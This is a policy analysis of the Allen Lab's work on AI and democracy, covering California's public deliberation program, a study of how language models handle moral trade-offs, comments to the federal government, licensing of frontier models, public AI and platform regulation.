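The article credits the plan with shaping decisions to bury power lines, set fire-resistant building standards and speed up permits. Officials might well have done some of this anyway, as these are common responses to a wildfire. A fair test would be to look for decisions that changed after officials read the plan, or at least for a popular proposal they had not already been considering.

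The program then opened a statewide deliberation on what government should do about AI's economic effects. The program's future was uncertain because, as a columnist at democracy.community pointed out, it depended on the support of Governor Gavin Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027. The new law, AB 2103, is meant to let the program continue across administrations, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

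The bill may not guarantee much. According to its digest at CalMatters, the deliberations depend on the legislature funding them. The bill was also deliberately vague about what counts as deliberation and which technologies the state should use, according to democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*. This leaves room to improve the process, but a later governor could also keep the name and run something closer to an online survey.

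David Altman, a political scientist in Chile who studies direct democracy, is much more worried about AI and public participation. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that AI will make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, organize the signature drive and tailor the arguments to each voter. But that work is part of what made referendums legitimate, because a group that had to spend years collecting signatures also had to persuade people and build alliances, and its opponents had time to respond.

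He imagines a European country in 2029 where a well-funded AI campaign gets a mass deportation measure onto the ballot within weeks, fills online forums with fake citizens, and wins with 58 percent of the vote. The scenario is plausible but isn't evidence, and some of his real examples are weak. For instance, he says the 2016 Brexit vote saw "similar dynamics", although campaigners then had nothing like today's generative AI.

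Altman's argument applies most directly to binding votes that private groups can start. Engaged California is advisory and the state runs it, so a wealthy campaign would gain less by capturing it. People could still pose as invented citizens on an open online platform, and they would have more reason to if officials followed its recommendations closely. Altman's preferred alternative, "Augmented Deliberation", is close to what the Allen Lab supports. He would protect it with watermarks on AI-generated content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms.

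### Local government in Massachusetts

The lab has done its most practical work in its home state. *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts* (2026) examines how the state's municipalities use technology to engage residents, make decisions and deliver services. The Ash Center calls it the first comprehensive analysis of the subject. Such a study can show what technology towns use and where there are gaps, but it would take further work to find out whether residents are better served.

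Open Book addresses one of those everyday problems. Most municipalities publish their budgets as PDFs, which are awkward to search or compare. Open Book is a free, open-source alternative that a town owns and runs itself, so the town doesn't need a vendor. But someone at town hall has to maintain it, which may be difficult in a small town with few technical staff.

Some of the lab's concerns have little to do with AI. A September 2026 commentary discusses local cable access channels, a source of community information that loses funding as households cancel cable television. In the same month, the lab listed *Designing Democratic Engagement with AI*, a free, self-paced course that teaches public officials to plan, run and learn from consultations. It builds on earlier workshops with InnovateUS, a training program for public servants. The course may be more useful than another tool, since a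 city that collects comments well but has no plan for using them will only disappoint people.

### Moral advice from AI models

People also ask AI for help with private decisions. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) cites a study in which Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The New York Times's ethics columnist. To assess whether such trust is justified, the paper proposes judging a model's "ethical-moral intelligence" on four dimensions: expertise (knowing about moral issues and arguing well for an answer), sensitivity (noticing that a situation raises a moral issue), coherence (making choices that match stated beliefs) and transparency (being open about values and reasoning).

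Their experiment tested sensitivity using dilemmas from Hanselmann and Tanner's 2008 study of human decisions, which distinguished between "sacred" values, such as human safety, and "secular" ones, such as profit. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, and the moral answer is clear. A routine trade-off involves only secular values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a chief executive can afford to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

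In April 2025 Hubbard and colleagues gave these dilemmas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90b. They ran each model 15 times, each time in a new conversation, and asked it to choose on a sliding scale and rate how difficult the decision was. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. The results for all 60 trials were as follows.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Chose first option | Undecided | Chose second option |
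|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The models rated tragic choices as much harder than taboo ones, as people do. People also find tragic choices harder than routine ones, but the models as a group did not. The main finding was that the models chose the same option in 87 percent of trials on tragic dilemmas, while human participants in earlier research split roughly evenly. The models preferred worker safety to cutting pollution, and flood prevention to vocational training. Hubbard and colleagues inferred a hidden hierarchy that puts immediate threats to human safety first, and they compared the models' professed difficulty to crocodile tears.

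The order of the options could explain part of this apparent hierarchy, since language models sometimes favor the answer they read first. The safety option came first in both tragic dilemmas, and the working paper does not report any trials with the order reversed. Across all 180 decisions, the models chose the second option only five times. Even in routine choices, where no sacred value was at stake, they chose the first option 26 times and the second three times.

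The comparison with people is also imperfect. A group of people can split evenly because its members hold different firm views. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person the same question 15 times. Agreement among models from four companies is more surprising, but those models were trained on much of the same text.

A consistent choice also doesn't prove that the stated difficulty was false. A triage nurse may find it painful to choose between patients and still always treat the most urgent one first. The models' answers were milder on tragic dilemmas, averaging 2.65 on the sliding scale, compared with 1.48 on taboo ones. Lower numbers meant a stronger preference for the first option. The Ash Center's media release *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes "sweeping, decisive choices", which is stronger than those averages support.

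Despite these objections, someone who asks for advice may still mistake a model's fixed preference for careful thought about their situation. Hubbard and colleagues recommend that models point out competing values and perhaps decline to recommend an action. They also propose replacing single benchmark scores with badges for particular moral competencies, so that an institution could require certain badges before using a model for high-stakes decisions.

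Applying the results to newer models without repeating the test would be unwise. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the study in 2026, about a year after the trials, and developers have since replaced all four models. The four also differed a good deal. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings followed the human pattern in 87 percent of its trials, and Claude's in 7 percent.

The results also depend on the choice of dilemmas. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than non-expert people on standard ethical cases. When the researchers wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at spotting what mattered. Hubbard and colleagues used well-known dilemmas that state the conflict openly, so their test may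 overstate how well the same models notice moral problems in ordinary conversation. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues more optimistically that current models are much closer to some kinds of moral competence than most people think. Repeating the 60 trials on current models, with the options in both orders, would be cheap and would show whether the hierarchy is real.

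## What has it asked governments to do, and what came of it?

The Allen Lab has given the federal government most of its advice in writing, through the GETTING-Plurality network. Since 2023 the network has answered three requests for ideas about national AI policy and one for comments on technical guidance. Anyone can reply to such requests, and the government rarely explains what it did with a reply. Hubbard and Stanger note in *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan* that the comments are not official positions of the Ash Center.

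### Comments to the federal government

The first request came from the Biden administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which used *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to ask for help with a national AI strategy. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network sent back three memos, summarized in its *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. The first was about using AI to strengthen democracy and protecting democratic institutions from it. The second sorted AI systems into tiers by hazard and set out ways to organize regulation. The third, written with the think tank New America, was about growth and good jobs.

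The promised strategy does not appear to have come out, but in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. This fits the second memo, but GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* had also asked for reports on large training runs, so the similarity is weak evidence that the memo influenced the order. Allen and colleagues, who reused parts of the memos in the Roadmap, thought the order overlooked risks to democratic and political stability, which were the subject of the first memo and the topic closest to the network's purpose.

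The GETTING-Plurality Research Network commented on draft technical guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models and wrote voluntary standards. In *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance*, members praised the draft but objected that it let developers decide how much risk was acceptable. They expected market incentives to make many companies underrate the danger. They wanted developers to publish, early in a project, criteria for blocking or reversing a release, and to report misuse quickly to the authorities. They also pointed out that the draft offered little on open-source models, since advice on preventing theft is of little use for a model that anyone can download.

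The Trump administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In its reply, the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) asked the government to support publicly owned AI infrastructure, keep the AI Safety Institute and spread its contracts among several technology companies. It wanted agencies to record decisions they made with AI, and to keep confidential data out of commercial models unless protections were in place. It also suggested a government works program for people who lose their jobs to AI.

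The comment is much milder than the Roadmap, although three of the Roadmap's six authors contributed to it. A year after proposing to license laboratories, they asked the administration to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary", and they left out voting reform. They were presumably trying to be useful to an administration that had promised to deregulate, so the comment doesn't show what the network would ask of a government that agreed with it.

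The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, and parts of it match the comment. The administration kept a federal body to evaluate advanced models, the Safety Institute, which it had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also supported retraining for workers. But it departed from the comment on regulation, telling agencies to look for rules to remove. The network had asked the United States to lead work on global standards, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, while the administration criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations.

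The overlap is poor evidence of influence. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, published 10,068 responses to the request. Others, including the think tank IFP, also asked the government to build its capacity to evaluate models.

In late April 2025, according to Mondaq, the administration asked for comments again, this time on a plan for AI research and development. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) wanted Congress to make the National AI Research Resource permanent through the CREATE AI Act. The resource gives researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. The network also asked for research on the moral reasoning of models, ways to tell real content from synthetic content, and online platforms that serve civic purposes instead of capturing attention. It proposed badges and impact assessments as alternatives to technical benchmarks.

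Several of these requests would have funded the kind of work the network does, and the network cited its own forthcoming experiment on moral dilemmas as evidence of the need. This is normal in such comments, but officials had reason to discount the requests a little. The administration does not appear to have published a finished 2025 research plan. The closest document for comparison is its Action Plan, in which it supported the research resource and better evaluation of AI but offered nothing like the network's program for democratic platforms.

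### The fate of the licensing proposal

The Roadmap's strongest demand on AI companies was licensing. Biden's order required companies with enough computing power to register with the Commerce Department, but they did not need its permission to work. Allen and colleagues wanted to build on the order with a regulator that would require companies to get permission, hold laboratories to standards for testing and security, and set conditions for release.

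Others had already proposed licensing. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023) supported a tiered federal license like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put forward. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had considered licensing in a paper on regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Tantum Collins, a co-author of that paper, listed the network as his affiliation and later commented on the Roadmap. So the network took part in the discussion that made licensing familiar, but didn't start it.

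President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the registration scheme. According to an analysis at Just Security, a president cannot impose mandatory licensing by executive order unless an existing law allows it or Congress passes a new one. Mark and Scher (2025) add in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that a licensing scheme could also be vulnerable in court under the First Amendment and administrative law.

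In 2026 the government nevertheless acquired something close to a licensing power. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory license.

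Ten days later the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The restrictions forced both models off the market, and the Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July.

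Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the program was voluntary "in name only". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, he granted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objected to the secrecy and the lack of any authority from Congress. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

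The arrangement differs from the Roadmap's regulator in several ways.

| | The Roadmap's regulator | The 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Commerce Department, working with Energy and Homeland Security | National security agencies, with Commerce using export controls |
| What brings a model under review | The prospect of new capabilities | Advanced cyber capabilities, by a classified test |
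| What the developer must do | Hold a license and meet standards for testing, security and release | Formally nothing, though refusing may be costly |
| Wider aims | Public health, democratic stability and economic inclusion | Cybersecurity and American leadership in AI |

The lack of published rules matters most. Conner imagined an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuses it to the Democrats, without anyone outside finding out. Formal licensing alone would not prevent such favoritism, because officials can abuse licensing too. Companies need published criteria and a quick way to challenge a decision in court, and the Roadmap has little on either. Conner asked Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, by a fellow at the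 Federation of American Scientists, proposed outside assessment of models and published criteria for choosing partners.

### Public AI and the states

The lab's other answer to corporate power is public AI, which means models, computing power or services that a public body provides in the public interest. In its 2025 comments, the network called this a complement to private AI and argued for it mainly on national security grounds. A government that relies on a few companies can get into trouble when their interests differ from its own.

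Nathan Sanders and Alex Pascal think the states should try public AI first. In *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI* (2025), they point out that Americans trust state and local governments more than the federal government, and that states could use AI to deliver services and benefits. A failed experiment in one state would also do less damage than a failed national one.

Some states have started with computing power. In 2024, New York launched Empire AI, a computing center for its universities with more than $400 million in public and private money. California passed a law in 2025 creating a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Such sums are large for academic research but small compared with what the leading AI companies spend, so a state is unlikely to train a model that rivals theirs. It could more easily adapt an existing model to a narrow job, such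 as helping people apply for benefits, and run it on computers the state controls.

Other countries use the label "public AI" for very different things. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), which acknowledges help from Pascal and Schneier, covers nine governments. The paper found four models, which the Economic Security Project's *Public Options* lists as outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. A government that pays a company to run its AI may get a good service, but it remains as dependent on that company as before. The lab's argument about concentrated power therefore supports only some of what people call public AI.

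The argument from trust is also weaker than it looks, because people may trust their state to fix roads without wanting it to run a chatbot that knows their medical history. Schneier raised a related concern in 2025, when he testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. According to the Ash Center's summary, he warned that DOGE's careless handling of federal data had exposed citizens' information to foreign adversaries and criminals. The lab also published its own guide to what DOGE was doing with the data. Anyone who wants the government to own more AI has to explain how to keep the records that AI would use from being exposed in the same way.

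Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, worry that states may resist industry pressure less well than people hope, that their rules will form a patchwork, and that American diplomacy on AI will suffer. These are good objections to leaving regulation to the states, but they apply less to a state that builds a service for its own residents. Federal preemption also applies less to such a state. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a plan for the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws on AI, but the national law the order proposes would leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI themselves.

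Public AI is also hard to reconcile with the Roadmap's proposed global ban on "unregulated release to open source". A state with a modest budget would probably start from an open model, because it could inspect it, change it and keep using it if the developer stopped supporting it. If the best models stay closed, public bodies must rent them or settle for weaker ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that this would produce "digital feudalism".

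The two positions are compatible if spreading ownership doesn't require giving everyone a copy of the model. GovAI argued in its 2023 comment that democratizing AI is ultimately about distributing the benefits widely and fairly. A public laboratory could keep a dangerous model secure and still let everyone use it. The Roadmap objects only to unregulated release, so a regulator could approve open models that pass safety tests. But someone would have to decide which models are safe enough to release, and a strict standard would leave public AI more dependent on the large companies. The network promoted public AI in its 2025 comments without discussing this problem.

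Countries that don't build frontier models face the same choice. Jeremy McKey, a fellow at the lab, discussed India's AI Impact Summit in a commentary on how the spread of AI into ordinary use, known as diffusion, affects sovereignty and democracy. A country can benefit greatly from AI developed elsewhere, but its supplier's government may cut it off. The controls on Anthropic showed that this risk is real. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) described the message to the rest of the world as a warning not to build its future on American AI.

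### Platforms and public meetings

The lab has also taken an interest in social media laws such as the Digital Choice Act, which Utah passed in 2025 with bipartisan support. The Ash Center describes the act as a way to give people more choice and ownership of their personal data while encouraging competition. Its main tool is portability, which lets users take their data and connections to another service, so they can leave a platform without losing touch with everyone on it. Because such a law doesn't require the state to decide which posts are harmful, it threatens free speech less than most proposals about social media do.

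Stanger, Lanier and Tang go much further and propose ending Section 230. They want online public spaces that use models "optimized for public interest rather than attention metrics", in the words of the Ash Center. The network's comment on the research plan draws on the same distinction between what people say and what a company's software promotes for profit. On this view, what people say deserves constitutional protection, while promoting it for profit is commercial conduct for which a company should answer in court like any other business.

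The free-speech objection is that companies would respond to lawsuits by deleting far more than they need to. A platform with millions of posts can't check whether each accusation is true, so the safest course is to remove any post that draws a complaint, including true ones about powerful people. Or it might stop moderating. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly because a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher for moderating its message boards. Small platforms would suffer most, since they can least afford lawyers.

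The distinction between speech and amplification is also hard to apply. Every platform has to show posts in some order, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated at least some of these choices as protected expression. The argument for full repeal seems to support a narrower law that would keep a company's immunity for hosting a post but remove it when the company promotes the post to hold people's attention.

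In Massachusetts the lab has taken on a smaller problem, how the state's Open Meeting Law applies to online discussion. The law bars a majority of a town board from discussing public business outside a public meeting, even in writing. If three members of a five-person board answer a resident in the same Facebook thread, they may break the law by accident. In August 2026 the lab published a brief on updating the law for digital tools without weakening transparency, and a guide for officials who have to follow the current version. The guide may well be useful sooner, because it doesn't require the legislature to act.

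After the November elections, the lab also published a brief on what the results mean for technology policy. It covers local ballot measures and newly elected officials' proposals, which fits the lab's interest in the states.

### Signs of influence

The record contains little evidence that any official acted differently because of the lab. Neither the 2026 executive order nor the Action Plan credits the network, but that proves little because such documents rarely credit outside advice.

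The clearest contact with lawmakers was over Section 230. Stanger testified at a House hearing on it in April 2024, and a month later the committee's Republican chair and its senior Democrat released a draft bill to end the law. The timing suggests her testimony may have had some influence, but the other witnesses were also critics of Section 230, and the committee had probably chosen its direction before it invited them. The draft did not become law. In Utah, the lab explained the Digital Choice Act to readers, but there is no sign that it helped write the act.

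The network's listed members and alumni mostly work at universities, technology companies and nonprofits, so the list doesn't show a path into government either. The center has not named a town that uses Open Book, its free budget tool, though the tool is new. There is more evidence of influence among funders. The lab contributed to a David and Lucile Packard Foundation report that maps the field of AI and democracy, and such reports can affect who gets grants.

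The Open Meeting Law brief may be the easiest proposal to trace because it proposes that one legislature, that of Massachusetts, change one statute. A new session begins there in January 2027.
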